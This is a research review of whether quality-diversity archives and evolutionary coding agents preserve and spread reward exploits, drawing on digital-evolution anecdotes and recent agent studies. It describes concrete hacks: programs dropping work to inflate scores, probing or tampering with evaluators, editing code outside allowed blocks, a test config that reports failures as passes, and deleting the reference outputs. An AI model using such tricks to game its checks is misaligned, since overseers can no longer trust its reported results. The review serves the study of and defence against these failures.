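# Do quality-diversity archives preserve and spread reward exploits as stepping stones?

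## How quality-diversity archives work, and what counts as a reward exploit

A quality-diversity archive stores solutions found during an automated search. It keeps the best solution found so far of each kind, even if that solution scores poorly, whereas many search methods keep only the best solution overall or a small group of near-best ones. Researchers built the early archives to evolve robots and virtual creatures. More recently, developers have used them in systems where a language model writes and rewrites computer programs.

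Some programs get high scores by exploiting the code that scores them. An archive that admits such a program may keep it, and the search may then copy the exploit into later programs and improve it. The archive may also keep programs without exploits that a search that keeps only the top scorer would discard. The outcome depends largely on how the archive admits programs and how the search selects which ones to modify.

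### The evolutionary loop and MAP-Elites

An evolutionary search picks a stored solution, the parent, and makes a changed copy, the child. An evaluator, which is code or a model, runs the child and gives it a numerical score. The search then keeps or discards the child and repeats the process. If it keeps only the top scorers, the stored solutions usually end up as variations on one design.

Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, introduced an algorithm called MAP-Elites that changes the last step. The user first chooses a few measurable features; for walking robots these might be height and weight. The measured features of a solution x make up its descriptor, d(x). MAP-Elites cuts the range of each feature into intervals, which produces a grid of cells, and each cell holds one solution, its elite. With f(x) for the score, the algorithm runs as follows:

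1. Generate a batch of random solutions, measure the score and descriptor of each, and place each in its cell. Where several land in one cell, keep the highest scorer.
2. Pick a filled cell at random, with equal chances for all, and copy its elite.
3. Change the copy at random, or mix it with another elite, to get a child x′.
4. Run x′ to obtain f(x′) and d(x′).
5. If the cell for d(x′) is empty, x′ enters. If a solution x already occupies it, x′ enters only when f(x′) > f(x), and x is discarded.
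6. Return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

Each solution competes only with the occupant of its own cell. The score in a filled cell can rise but never fall, so the total over the grid never falls either, as Chen and Cheng (2026) point out in *GAE*.

Suppose an archive of route-planning programs has one cell for short programs and one for long ones. The short cell holds a legitimate program that scores 40, and the long cell holds one that scores 55. A new short program then scores 90 by using a bug in the evaluator. It replaces the legitimate short program and stays until another short program scores above 90, which perhaps no legitimate program can do. The long program keeps its place because programs compete only within their own cell.

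How an archive selects parents matters as much as how it admits children. Default MAP-Elites gives every elite the same chance of selection, so a program with 90 points produces no more children on average than one with 55. Chatzilygeroudis, Cully and colleagues (2020) note in *Quality-Diversity Optimization* that as the archive grows, each elite's chance shrinks, which weakens the pressure towards better solutions. Some systems therefore favour parents that are unusual, or parents whose earlier children entered the archive. If a system favours parents with accepted children, an exploit that easily yields accepted variants would become a parent more and more often.

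### Why designers keep low scorers

Designers keep low-scoring solutions because following the score can lead a search away from the goal. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, use the example of a woven finger trap. Pulling your fingers apart doesn't free them; you have to push them together first, which seems to make things worse. They call a problem deceptive when a reasonable evolutionary search that follows the score is unlikely to reach the goal in a reasonable time. The intermediate solutions on the way to the goal are called stepping stones, and in a deceptive problem some of them score badly.

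Their remedy, novelty search, drops the score altogether. It rewards a solution for behaving differently from the solutions seen before. The novelty of x is its mean distance to its k nearest neighbours in behaviour space:

ρ(x) = (1/k) · [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

Here μ₁ to μₖ are the neighbours, drawn from the current population and from an archive of past solutions. A solution enters this archive if its novelty exceeds a threshold when it appears. The score plays no part, so a reward exploit gains nothing from scoring highly, though it can still enter if its behaviour is unusual enough.

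Lehman and Stanley tested the idea on simulated robots in two mazes. Score-based search rewarded a robot for finishing close to the goal, and dead ends near the goal served as traps. Novelty search rewarded it for finishing somewhere new. On the harder maze, novelty search found a solution in 39 of 40 runs, score-based search in 3, and random selection in 4. On the easier maze, novelty search and score-based search always succeeded, but score-based search needed about three times as many evaluations. These results show that following the score can be the wrong policy even when the score looks sensible. However, Lehman and Stanley designed the mazes to be deceptive, and a robot's final position describes its behaviour in a maze very well, so we shouldn't expect as large a gap on every problem.

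A weakness of rewarding only novelty is that most ways of being different are useless. In *Evolving a Diversity of Creatures through Novelty Search and Local Competition*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) evolved virtual creatures that differed in height, mass and number of active joints. They rewarded each creature for novelty and for how many of its 15 nearest neighbours in body shape it outperformed at travelling. A tall, light creature therefore competed with other tall, light creatures and did not have to outrun a squat one. The populations covered more body types and did better within each type than populations in which all creatures competed on distance, but their top score was lower than that achieved by combining novelty with global competition. MAP-Elites keeps local competition but replaces the neighbour count with a fixed grid.

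An archive can also help a search reach a higher top score. Mouret and Clune evolved small neural networks to recognise patterns on an eight-pixel retina, with 20 runs for each method. MAP-Elites found better single networks than an evolutionary search that selected for performance alone, which they attributed to deception in the problem. When they traced the ancestry of four randomly chosen elites, the lineages passed through many regions of the grid. Four lineages is a small sample, and Mouret and Clune described their data as preliminary, but the pattern shows why archives are attractive, since a solution stored in one cell can help the search reach a solution in another. The mechanism does not exclude solutions that exploit the reward, so these could serve as stepping stones too.

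### Islands and evolutionary coding agents

Designers can also keep variety by splitting the population into islands that evolve separately and occasionally exchange solutions. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that works this way and evolves short programs with a language model. FunSearch periodically wipes the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest, then restarts each one from a clone of one of the best programs on the surviving islands. It discards programs that crash, run too long or produce invalid output. An exploit normally passes that filter because its output counts as valid, and an island that holds one is likely to survive the wipes.

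CodeEvolve, an open-source system described in *CODEEVOLVE* (Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025), limits exchange between islands. It copies top programs to neighbouring islands, but never an island's single best program, and a program can leave its home island only once. Each island also has its own MAP-Elites archive. When CodeEvolve is refining good programs, it samples parents in proportion to one over their rank. On an island with 100 programs, the top program has about a 19% chance of selection, compared with 1% under equal chances. Because only rank counts, a top program with a wildly inflated score is no more likely to be selected than one with a narrow lead.

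AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's successor to FunSearch, is the best-known evolutionary coding agent, a system in which a language model rewrites stored programs and an evaluator decides which rewrites to keep. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) show its loop in a few lines of code in *AlphaEvolve*. The controller samples a parent program from a database, along with other programs that serve as inspirations. It builds a prompt from their code and scores, with instructions for proposing a change. The language model replies with a diff, a list of passages to replace and the new text for each. The controller applies the diff to the parent, runs the resulting child program through the evaluator, and adds the child and its results to the database, where it can later be sampled as a parent or an inspiration.

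The user supplies the evaluator, a function that returns one or more scores, and marks the blocks of code that the model may rewrite. The rest of the code stays fixed. Novikov and colleagues disclose little about the database. Its algorithm draws on MAP-Elites and island models, but they don't specify the descriptors or the admission rule. The mechanics are easier to see in OpenEvolve, an open-source counterpart. According to Chen and Cheng, it places programs on a grid of features, admits a child only if it beats the program already in its cell, and runs several islands with periodic migration.

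Inspirations let programs share ideas in a way that older evolutionary systems mostly didn't. Random mutation changes a genome without regard to what it does, but a language model reads the programs in its prompt and can copy a trick from one into another. Assumpção and colleagues rely on this when they ask the model to work ideas from inspiration programs into the parent. An exploit can be copied the same way, so a child can receive it without descending from the program that had it first.

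### What counts as a reward exploit

A program's intended value is how well it does the job its designers want done, whether or not anyone measures this. The score is a proxy for that value. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero (2026) gives everyday examples: passing unit tests is a proxy for working code, and user ratings are a proxy for helpful conversation. A reward exploit is a program that gets a higher score than its intended value justifies, by using a flaw in the evaluator or tampering with the evaluator. Most of the literature calls this practice reward hacking. A bizarre program that does the job is not an exploit, and neither is a useless program with a low score.

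Sometimes the evaluator works as written, but the designers chose the wrong thing to measure. Rogero recalls a simulated boat that circled to collect power-ups and never finished its race.

In other cases the evaluator has a bug and doesn't measure what its designers intended. *Evolution or Illusion* (2026) found a clear example in a benchmark for scheduling database transactions, where faster schedules score higher. The validity check confirmed that a schedule was a reordering of the transactions it contained, but not that it contained all 100. One evolved program scheduled only one transaction per workload and scored about four times as high as any earlier result. Another dropped about 45 transactions from one workload but completed the other two workloads, which shows that part of an exploiting program's score can be legitimate.

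Tampering goes further because the program, or the agent that writes it, interferes with the scoring itself. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, lists altering the evaluation machinery as a form of reward hacking. Its audit counts an attempt only if the agent carried out the action and the commands themselves show its purpose.

Real cases do not always fit one category. *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026) reports that, on a cloud-scheduling task, a program searched the chain of running functions for the evaluator and tried to use it to test candidate answers. The program altered nothing, but it was using machinery the task had not offered it. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) reports a different mixture in an OpenEvolve search for rules that decide which stored data a language model should drop from memory.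 The evaluator never checked that the list of items to keep had the permitted length, which is a bug, and OpenEvolve also failed to stop the model from editing code outside the marked blocks. When the evaluator is itself a trained model, it is hard to say whether a mistake is a bug or a poor measure. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts such a case from Rainbow Teaming, a project that searched for prompts that make language models misbehave. The evaluator there began to label safe answers as unsafe.

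The distinctions are still worth keeping because the repairs differ. A missing check requires a line of code, a bad measure requires a better one, and tampering requires isolating the evaluator from the program. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, warns against combining different mechanisms into one rate. Tampering also poses a special problem for archives because, in the usual formulation, one function returns both the score and the descriptor. A program that controls that function could set its own cell as well as its score.

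### Preservation, spread and accumulation

Saying that exploits "persist" or "take hold" in an archive can mean several things. One is preservation, which means that an exploit stays in the archive. Showing preservation requires snapshots of the archive over time, and attributing it to the archive also requires a comparison with a search that has no archive. Under the MAP-Elites rule, preservation is almost automatic whenever no program in the cell that doesn't exploit the reward can match the exploit's score. Finding an exploit in a final archive is therefore weak evidence for anything beyond its survival.

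An exploit spreads when copies of it fill more of the archive. If scores and descriptors do not vary from run to run, an exact copy cannot spread on a single grid, because it lands in the original's cell and fails to beat the original's score. The exploit has to appear in programs that differ in some measured feature. Exact copies do spread between islands, through migration. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes the feared mechanism, in which one inflated score dominates the choice of parents. Confirming this mechanism requires tracing where each program got the exploit as well as counting exploits, since a language model may find the same bug many times independently.

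The most demanding claim is that exploits accumulate, meaning that later programs extend an exploit into something new. Novikov and colleagues report that one set of legitimate improvements to a matrix-multiplication program took 15 mutations. An accumulating exploit would develop through a similar series of steps, each keeping the earlier trick and adding to it. The best test would be to remove the early exploit, run the search again, and see whether the later one still appears.

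A missing link in a program's ancestry record is poor evidence that an exploit arose independently. CodeEvolve deletes a program's link to its parent when the program migrates, and parent links also omit anything the model borrowed from an inspiration program.

None of the three claims implies the others. An exploit can sit in one cell for a whole run and have no surviving children. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) reports that in one run on the transaction-scheduling task, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used the same exploit, but such repetition adds nothing new to the exploit. A child that improves an exploit within the same cell replaces its parent, so the exploit can grow more elaborate while occupying only one cell, and its original version is lost. A line of descent can also pass through an exploit and end in a legitimate program, if a later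 change removes the exploit and keeps some useful code that came with it. The exploit is a stepping stone in that case too, though not the kind critics have in mind.

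## The case that archives keep exploits alive and build on them

The argument against archives is that the rules that protect promising low scorers also protect exploits. Roboticists found that MAP-Elites archives fill up with undeserved elites when measurements are noisy, and more recent writers on AI agents argue that a stored exploit passes to later generations. These points make a stronger case together than separately, although some steps rest on observation and others only on reasoning.

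### How an exploit could survive and reproduce

Exploits often behave differently from legitimate programs. A program that schedules one transaction out of 100, for example, will probably have an unusual running time and output size. If the descriptor captures such a difference, the exploit lands in a cell that few legitimate programs have reached. If that cell is empty, MAP-Elites admits the exploit whatever its score.

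The closest observation comes from *A Framework for Automatic Behavior Generation in Multi-Function Swarms* (Engebraaten, Moen and colleagues, 2020), which used MAP-Elites to evolve drone swarm controllers that differed in how well they explored an area, kept up a radio network and located a transmitter. When the team ran selected controllers 1,000 times each, many turned out to hold cells at the very edge of what they could do. The team suspects that MAP-Elites favours erratic controllers, because one lucky run can put them in a cell that is hard to reach. This is luck rather than an exploit, but the team had found a real exploit in earlier experiments, which measured exploration by the average number of visits to each square of the map. Swarms earned credit by shuttling between two squares, so the team switched to the median. Exploration was part of the descriptor in this work, so a shuttling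 swarm could have taken a cell meant for good explorers.

An exploit doesn't always have an unusual descriptor value, though. If the descriptor records program length, a one-line trick hardly changes it, so the exploit lands in its parent's cell and has to beat its parent's score to enter the archive.

Once an exploit enters the archive, it stays until a program in the same cell outscores it. In unusual regions of descriptor space, even the best legitimate program may score very low, and some cells may have no legitimate program at all, so a low-scoring exploit can stay there permanently. This follows from the admission rule, but how often exploits land in such cells has to be measured.

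Under uniform parent sampling, the search keeps selecting the exploit as a parent and making modified copies of it. A language model that edits a parent usually leaves most of the code unchanged, so the child inherits the exploit unless an edit removes or breaks it. Some copies may land in new cells, and others may improve the exploit, which would make it a stepping stone to a better one.

However, an exploit that recurs wasn't necessarily inherited. The search in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* produced two reward hacks that relied on the same missing check, but the model could have found that gap independently each time.

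### An example with 100 cells

Suppose a hypothetical archive has 100 filled cells. One holds a weak exploit that scores 30, and the other 99 hold legitimate programs that score between 50 and 80. The search makes 500 children and picks a parent uniformly at random for each. On average, it picks the exploit 500 × 1/100 = 5 times. The chance that it never picks the exploit is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. A search that keeps only its ten best programs would drop the exploit immediately because all the legitimate programs score higher.

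How often an exploit is picked depends on the archive's size and the sampling rule. With 1,000 filled cells, the expected number of picks in 500 uniform draws falls to 0.5, and the chance of no picks rises to about 61%. Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues describe this weakening of selection in large archives. CodeEvolve's rank-based sampling would also pick a weak exploit rarely, about once in 500 draws if it ranked last among 100 programs.

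Now suppose the exploit has the highest score of all, and 60% of its children inherit the exploit and outscore every legitimate program. In the top-ten search, each of these children replaces the worst remaining legitimate program. If the search picks parents uniformly from the ten, the exploit fills all ten places after about 47 draws on average. In the archive, the exploit starts with a 1 in 100 chance of being picked as a parent, and a child that lands in its parent's cell adds no new copy. If variants of the exploit can reach only 12 cells, legitimate programs keep the other 88 however long the search runs.

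Part of this difference comes from comparing ten programs with 100. A search that kept its 100 best programs would need about 860 draws for the exploit to take over completely. An archive of 100 cells would need about 1,700, or roughly twice as many, if children were equally likely to land in any cell and the exploit worked in all of them. The grid gives lasting protection only in cells where the exploit can't work, and a trick that fools the evaluator regardless of what the rest of the program does might work in every cell.

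Archives therefore help weak exploits survive and may slow the spread of strong ones. Any slowing is weaker when a system gives high scorers more offspring, as CodeEvolve does. Strong exploits do sometimes take over, as in the run where the 69 best programs all used one exploit, but we can't tell from a takeover alone whether an archive slowed it.

### When copies of an exploit multiply

A simple condition describes whether an exploit spreads:

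R = n × p × q

Here n is the number of times the search picks a parent from a cell while that cell holds the exploit, p is the chance that a child keeps the exploit, and q is the chance that such a child gets into a cell the exploit doesn't already hold. R is the average number of new cells the exploit spreads to from each cell it holds. Copies tend to multiply when R is above 1 and to dwindle when it is below 1.

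For the five picks in the example, with p = 0.6 and q = 0.4, R is 5 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 1.2, so each round of copies is on average 20% larger than the one before. But a single exploit with R = 1.2 still has about a 69% chance of dying out if legitimate programs eventually displace every copy and the number of successful children follows a Poisson distribution.

R also changes during a run. Early on, many cells are empty, so q is high. As legitimate programs fill the grid and improve, a weak exploit takes fewer new cells and loses the ones it holds sooner. In the numerical case, R drops below 1 once q falls below one third. If no legitimate program can beat an exploit, its n keeps growing for as long as the search runs, and it stops spreading only when it runs out of cells it can reach.

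The best measurements of anything like p come from agents that share code without an archive. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained small open-weight models against an evaluator with known weaknesses, and the models learned to cheat. The researchers then showed the models' passing solutions to other models as reference code for different tasks. They counted a hack as confirmed only if the code contained a known trick, passed the weak evaluator and failed a strict one.

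One of the tricks was a configuration file that makes the testing software report failures as passes. With ten references to read, Claude Opus 4.7 produced confirmed hacks in 84.9% of its submissions, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 76.5%, Claude Opus 5 in 17.4%, and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%. A cruder trick, which ends the test run early and signals success, spread less, reaching 18.6% with Claude Opus 4.7. Hu and colleagues think the configuration file spreads better because it looks like reusable test infrastructure.

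These figures suggest that p depends heavily on the model and the exploit, so the 0.6 in the example isn't a typical value. They may also understate p for an evolutionary coding agent. The models in this experiment wrote new code after reading the references, whereas a model that edits an exploiting parent starts with code that already contains the exploit.

Hu and colleagues also passed code along chains of agents, where each agent read k passing programs from the agent before it. They compare a propagation factor with 1, much as in the condition above. Suppose a small share x of the programs are hacks. About kx of an agent's attempts will then include one hacked reference. Let θ₁ be the chance that the agent responds to one hacked reference with a hack, and u₀ its success rate when no reference is hacked. Hacks then make up roughly kxθ₁/u₀ of the next set of passing programs, so a rare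 hack grows when

kθ₁/u₀ > 1

The division by u₀ means that hacks do best where legitimate success is rare, and the experiments fit this. On the full set of tasks, legitimate solutions diluted the hacks as the chain went on. On tasks that a model solved no more than half the time, hacks persisted in several chains after the original cheating model had left, and with Gemini 3.1 Pro the early-exit trick became more common along the chain. If the same holds in archives, exploits should spread most easily through regions where the search has found few legitimate programs. But the chains are only a rough guide to archives, because they had no cells and didn't rank programs that passed.

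### Lucky scores that the archive never re-tests

Undeserved elites can also build up without any exploit. Many evaluations give a different result each time, because a simulated robot starts from a random position or a sensor is imprecise. Standard MAP-Elites tests each solution only once, so each cell keeps the solution with the highest measured score, which may not have the highest true score. Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues call this "undeserved preservation".

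The error grows with the number of attempts. If a search tests m near-copies that all have the same true score, the cell stores that score plus the largest of m random errors. For normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ, the largest error averages about 1.5σ for 10 tests, 2.5σ for 100 and 3.2σ for 1,000. If the true score is 50 and σ is 10, the stored score after 100 tests will be around 75, and a better program with a true score of 60 has only about a 7% chance of beating it in a single test.

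Flageat, Huber and colleagues (2025), in *Extract-QD Framework*, describe how stored scores can climb to unrealistic levels because only a luckier solution can displace a lucky one. Flageat and Cully (2023), in *Uncertain Quality-Diversity*, measured the problem on a simulated robot arm and three simulated walking robots. They re-tested the stored solutions 512 times and compared the results with the scores in the archive. MAP-Elites overstated the quality of its archive more than any other method they compared. On three of the four tasks, even a version that generated random solutions instead of modifying elites had a smaller error. They explain that MAP-Elites keeps testing similar solutions until one of them gets lucky, so parent sampling adds to the error caused by the admission rule.

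Noise in the descriptor puts solutions in the wrong cells. In *Fast and stable MAP-Elites in noisy domains using deep grids* (2020), Flageat and Cully added random errors to both scores and descriptors on three tasks. Repeated testing showed that fewer than 20% of the elites in standard MAP-Elites belonged in the cells they occupied. Engebraaten and colleagues found something similar with their swarms, where only the descriptors were noisy. An archive built by testing each controller once held 2,937 controllers, but only 700 cells remained filled after they tested each controller 100 more times and moved it to its proper cell. *Don't Bet on Luck Alone* (2023) calls archives like these "illusory archives".

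This is good evidence that archives preserve solutions with undeserved scores. It is weaker evidence that such solutions spread, because each child is evaluated separately and doesn't inherit its parent's luck. A working exploit does pass on its advantage. Erratic behaviour is an intermediate case, since a controller that behaves differently on every run can have erratic children, and near-copies of it may land in many different cells. Flageat and Cully (2023) cite this bias to explain why MAP-Elites collects solutions whose behaviour is hard to reproduce.

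Re-testing tends to lower the inflated scores of lucky elites. Extract-ME, the algorithm that Flageat and colleagues propose, spends a quarter of its evaluations re-testing elites already in the archive, and it matched or beat the best earlier methods on their benchmarks. But an exploit that works every time gets the same score on every test, and may look more reliable than the legitimate programs around it.

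In the 2023 experiments, testing every newcomer many times before admission produced smaller archives on two of the walking tasks. Flageat and Cully suggest that repeated testing excludes early, unreliable walkers that would have served as stepping stones to better ones. If they are right, some elites with undeserved scores are still useful parents, which gives designers a reason to tolerate them.

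### The claim that every descendant inherits an exploit

Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) make the broadest version of the inheritance argument in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, a survey of agents that change their own models, memories, tools or workflows. They argue that a single agent's exploit lasts only as long as the agent does, but an exploit that a search writes into the workflow blueprint, the design that later agents inherit, passes "to every descendant". They add that selection rarely favours the loss of a capability, so a dangerous one tends to stay once a lineage has acquired it, an effect they call a capability ratchet.

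Lin and colleagues argue for these claims but do not measure how exploits pass down a lineage. "Every descendant" is too strong if children sometimes lose the exploit. If each child has a 90% chance of keeping it, then without selection about 35% of lineages would still have it after ten generations. With a 60% chance, fewer than 1% would. Selection can offset these losses by removing children that lost the exploit, but MAP-Elites removes such a child only if it loses the competition for its own cell. A child without the exploit that lands in an empty cell enters the archive, even if its exploiting parent scores far higher.

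The survey includes an experiment on persistence, in which researchers tried to plant 40 attacks in Hermes, an open-source agent framework that writes new skills for itself. All 40 persisted. However, the researchers supplied the attacks, which didn't have to score well to be kept. The experiment shows that stored code can outlast the conversation that produced it, which is relevant to archives, but it doesn't show that a search would discover or favour exploits.

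Lin and colleagues also predict that the variants best at exploiting a flaw will survive in the greatest numbers, until the whole population exploits it. This fits a search in which high scorers have more offspring, but under uniform sampling the best exploiter is no more likely to be picked as a parent than any other elite. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* warns that one inflated score can dominate parent selection, which also applies only when selection favors high scorers. The paper introduces Vesper, a system that bars flagged hacks from becoming parents and uses islands rather than a MAP-Elites grid.

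Some evidence also counts against a general ratchet. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) follows a lineage of agents that rewrote the software around their language model and were selected on a numerical grade. The researchers tested the agents on 38 cases of writing fast code for graphics processors, a type of task not used in selection. The rate of reward hacking fell along the lineage, whereas it should have held steady or risen if selection on a score always entrenched cheating. The researchers couldn't tell which rewrites caused the fall, and an agent's general tendency to cheat isn't the same as a particular exploit preserved in stored code.

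## What the collected anecdotes of digital evolution show

Evolving programs exploited their evaluators long before language models wrote code, but for decades researchers mostly shared these stories by word of mouth. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) collected 32 anecdotes in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, chosen from 90 submissions to a call they sent to mailing lists for people who evolve programs, simulated creatures and robots. The anecdotes cover the work of more than 50 researchers, and the people who ran the experiments supplied the accounts and became co-authors.

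The collection has four categories. "Misspecified fitness functions" covers scores that don't measure what the experimenter wanted, and "unintended debugging" covers bugs in software or hardware. "Exceeded experimenter expectations" covers legitimate solutions that researchers hadn't thought of or had thought impossible, and "convergence with biology" covers results that resemble something in nature. The first two categories account for 11 of the 27 headings in the text, so more than half of the collection isn't mainly about exploits.

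First-hand accounts are good evidence that the reported events happened, and a single case proves that a kind of exploit is possible. The anecdotes don't show how often exploits occur, because the organisers picked them for surprise and nobody counted the uneventful runs. Published papers don't show this either, because researchers usually find an exploit while setting up an experiment, patch it, and report only the version that worked, as Lehman (2019) points out in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*. He thinks the field may underestimate the problem as a result.

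### Exploits that returned after a repair

The most stubborn case involved digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves. To study how they cope with high mutation rates, Charles Ofria, a researcher at Michigan State University, needed to stop them from evolving to copy faster. Whenever an organism mutated, his system paused, measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Copying speeds held steady for a while and then began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. The organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and copied quickly everywhere else.

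Ofria then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as the normal ones. This helped, but speeds still rose because the organisms now performed the tasks that sped up their copying only some of the time. An organism that did such a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and one that did it 90% of the time still had a 10% chance. The system tested organisms only when they mutated, so one lucky result was enough. One lucky result is also enough in standard MAP-Elites, which never re-tests its elites. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying speed along each lineage and deleting any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

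Peter Krčah, who bred simulated creatures to jump, also had to change his score. At first he scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. This usually produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but it sometimes produced tall towers that scored well without moving. He then scored creatures by how high they raised the block that had started out lowest. Some scores rose almost tenfold. The creatures with these scores had a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. They kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and toppled head first, which swung the foot high into the air. The new score no longer rewarded tall creatures for standing still, but they could still score well by falling over.

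William Punch had a similar experience when he worked with physicists to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The search scored each arrangement with the physicists' model of the forces between atoms. It put every atom at the same point in space, which the model did not rule out. The physicists patched the model, but the next results broke a different physical law, and they then ended the collaboration.

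Krčah's and Punch's searches could each have found the second flaw from scratch rather than by adapting the first exploit. Krčah's second score belonged to a new set of experiments, and Punch's team reran its search on the patched model. Ofria's organisms are better candidates for building on an earlier exploit, since halting on familiar inputs might have been a step towards performing tasks at random. However, the account doesn't say whether the same population continued after the repair.

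Fixing the exploits often worked in the end. Karl Sims scored virtual creatures on their average speed over ten simulated seconds, and they evolved into tall, rigid bodies that gained speed by falling over. He stopped this by letting each creature settle before scoring began. His swimmers twitched small body parts so fast that errors in the physics calculation pushed them through the water, and his jumpers knocked two corners of their own bodies together, which triggered a bug that threw them into the air. After Sims patched these bugs, the creatures evolved many ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics.

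### An exploit that raised other programs' scores

One anecdote does involve an exploit that affected programs other than the one that used it. GenProg repairs faulty software by evolving changes to it and testing the results. In one set of experiments, the score measured how closely a program's output matched the correct output stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores, although they were plainly still broken. One program had deleted the text files when it ran. With nothing left to compare against, the test function gave perfect scores to that program and all the others.

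The exploit spread in an unusual way, since the other programs didn't need to copy any code. The rate at which children inherit an exploit, which matters a lot in ordinary copying, made no difference here. Someone searching the programs for the file-deleting code might have found it in only one of them, even though the whole population's scores had become meaningless.

A MAP-Elites archive would offer little protection against this. Suppose it has 100 filled cells, none with a perfect score, when a program deletes the files. After that, the first program to land in each cell gets a perfect score and replaces the occupant, and nothing can later replace it because no score is higher. If each new program were equally likely to land in any cell, the archive would lose all its legitimate elites after about 520 more evaluations on average. Restoring the files wouldn't bring them back. Separate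 cells protect programs from each other's scores only if no program can change how the evaluator scores the others.

The paper that the collection cites for this story doesn't mention it, which fits Lehman's point about what gets published. In *Automated Program Repair through the Evolution of Assembly Code*, Schulte, Forrest and Weimer (2010) describe a search that used a single test-based score, with 40 programs per generation and at most ten generations. They do mention excluding two pieces of software because their test set-up didn't sufficiently isolate badly behaved variants.

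GenProg also produced exploits that affected only the program's own score. When researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory asked it to fix a faulty sorting program, it produced one that always returned an empty list, because their tests checked only that the output wasn't out of order. When another team limited how much processor time a program could use, GenProg produced programs that slept forever.

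### Two surprises from MAP-Elites

Only two of the anecdotes name MAP-Elites as the search method, and neither is a clear case of a reward exploit.

The better known anecdote comes from a project to help a six-legged robot keep walking after damage. Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *Robots that can adapt like animals*, used MAP-Elites to build a large collection of gaits in simulation. The score was walking speed, and the descriptor was six numbers, the share of time each leg's foot touched the ground. Each number could take five values from 0 to 1, which gives 5⁶ = 15,625 cells. A finished archive held about 13,000 gaits.

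One cell was for gaits in which no foot ever touches the ground. The team assumed it would stay empty, but the search filled it. Lehman and colleagues report that in the video, the robot had flipped onto its back and was walking on its elbows with its feet in the air.

The archive made this result much more likely. In MAP-Elites, an elbow-walker only had to reach the empty cell, at any speed, whereas in a search for the fastest gait overall it would have had to compete with robots that used their feet. Once the cell was filled, the search repeatedly picked parents from it. Cully and colleagues ran 40 million evaluations with uniform parent sampling, so if the archive had held 13,000 gaits throughout, each filled cell would have supplied a parent about 3,000 times.

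Whether the gait counts as an exploit depends on what the descriptor was meant to measure. The robot did move with its feet off the ground, so its score was accurate, and Lehman and colleagues therefore list the gait as a legitimate solution. But the team had thought of this cell as walking without using the legs, and the robot was using its legs, just not its feet. The gait also qualified partly because the simulation ignored the first few tenths of a second, when the robot was still turning over, whereas Sims had ignored the start of a trial to stop an exploit.

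An odd gait like this one may be useful for damage recovery, since a robot with broken feet might need it. A gait that worked only in simulation wouldn't do much harm, because Cully and colleagues treated the stored speeds as predictions, and the damaged robot tested a promising gait on the real floor before relying on it. Across four kinds of damage, it typically found a good gait after about eight trials. An archive of programs lacks this safeguard if developers use the programs without testing them independently.

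In the other MAP-Elites case, researchers wanted a variety of robot arm controllers that would move a small box on a table to as many different places as possible. In a follow-up experiment, they disabled the gripper so that it could not open or close, and expected the arm to do little more than push the box. MAP-Elites found a way to hit the box so that it forced the gripper's fingers apart and became wedged between them. The arm could then carry the box to many more positions. Lehman and colleagues classify this case as unintended debugging and say that it undermined the experimenters' intent. But if the aim was to learn what an arm with a broken gripper can do, this is a good solution, provided that a real gripper can withstand the force.

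The archive rewarded the trick because each new resting place for the box counted as a new success. Such tricks can also appear without an archive. In 1996, Moriarty and Miikkulainen evolved controllers for a simulated arm that had to reach a target in mid-air. They didn't know that a bug had disabled the arm's main motor. Evolution took five times as long as before, but it produced a controller that turned the elbow slowly away from the target and then whipped it back, so that inertia swung the whole robot round.

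Lehman describes an experiment outside the collection that comes closer to what critics of archives fear. Anh Nguyen and colleagues used a quality-diversity algorithm to find, in a single run, a diverse set of images that a neural network confidently misidentified. If the goal had been to draw recognisable objects, every one of these images would have been a reward exploit. The collection includes a related system, the Innovation Engine, which also used neural networks to judge evolved images. People could recognise many of its pictures, and a university art exhibition gave one submission an award. An archive can therefore fill with exploits when its evaluator is easy to fool in many ways, but the same general approach can also produce good work.

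This makes it hard to prevent exploits by blocking whatever looks strange. In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) illustrate the dilemma with two imaginary societies. In one, scientists study whatever interests them and share everything they find, including how to make better weapons. In the other, a central agency decides what they work on and what they may share, which greatly slows progress. Ecoffet and colleagues offer this as a metaphor and leave open how much a search can be controlled and still be creative.

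### A suspicious program that was correct

While testing a system for evolving programs across many computers, Babak Hodjat got a result that looked like cheating. The task was a multiplexer, a circuit that uses some of its inputs to decide which of the others to pass on. The evolved programs seemed to have too few rules to do this correctly, so the team suspected a fault in the scoring and tested a program on every possible input. A multiplexer with three selecting inputs and eight data inputs, for example, has 2,048 of these. The program got every case right. It needed so few rules because it used the order in which the system applied them as part of its logic.

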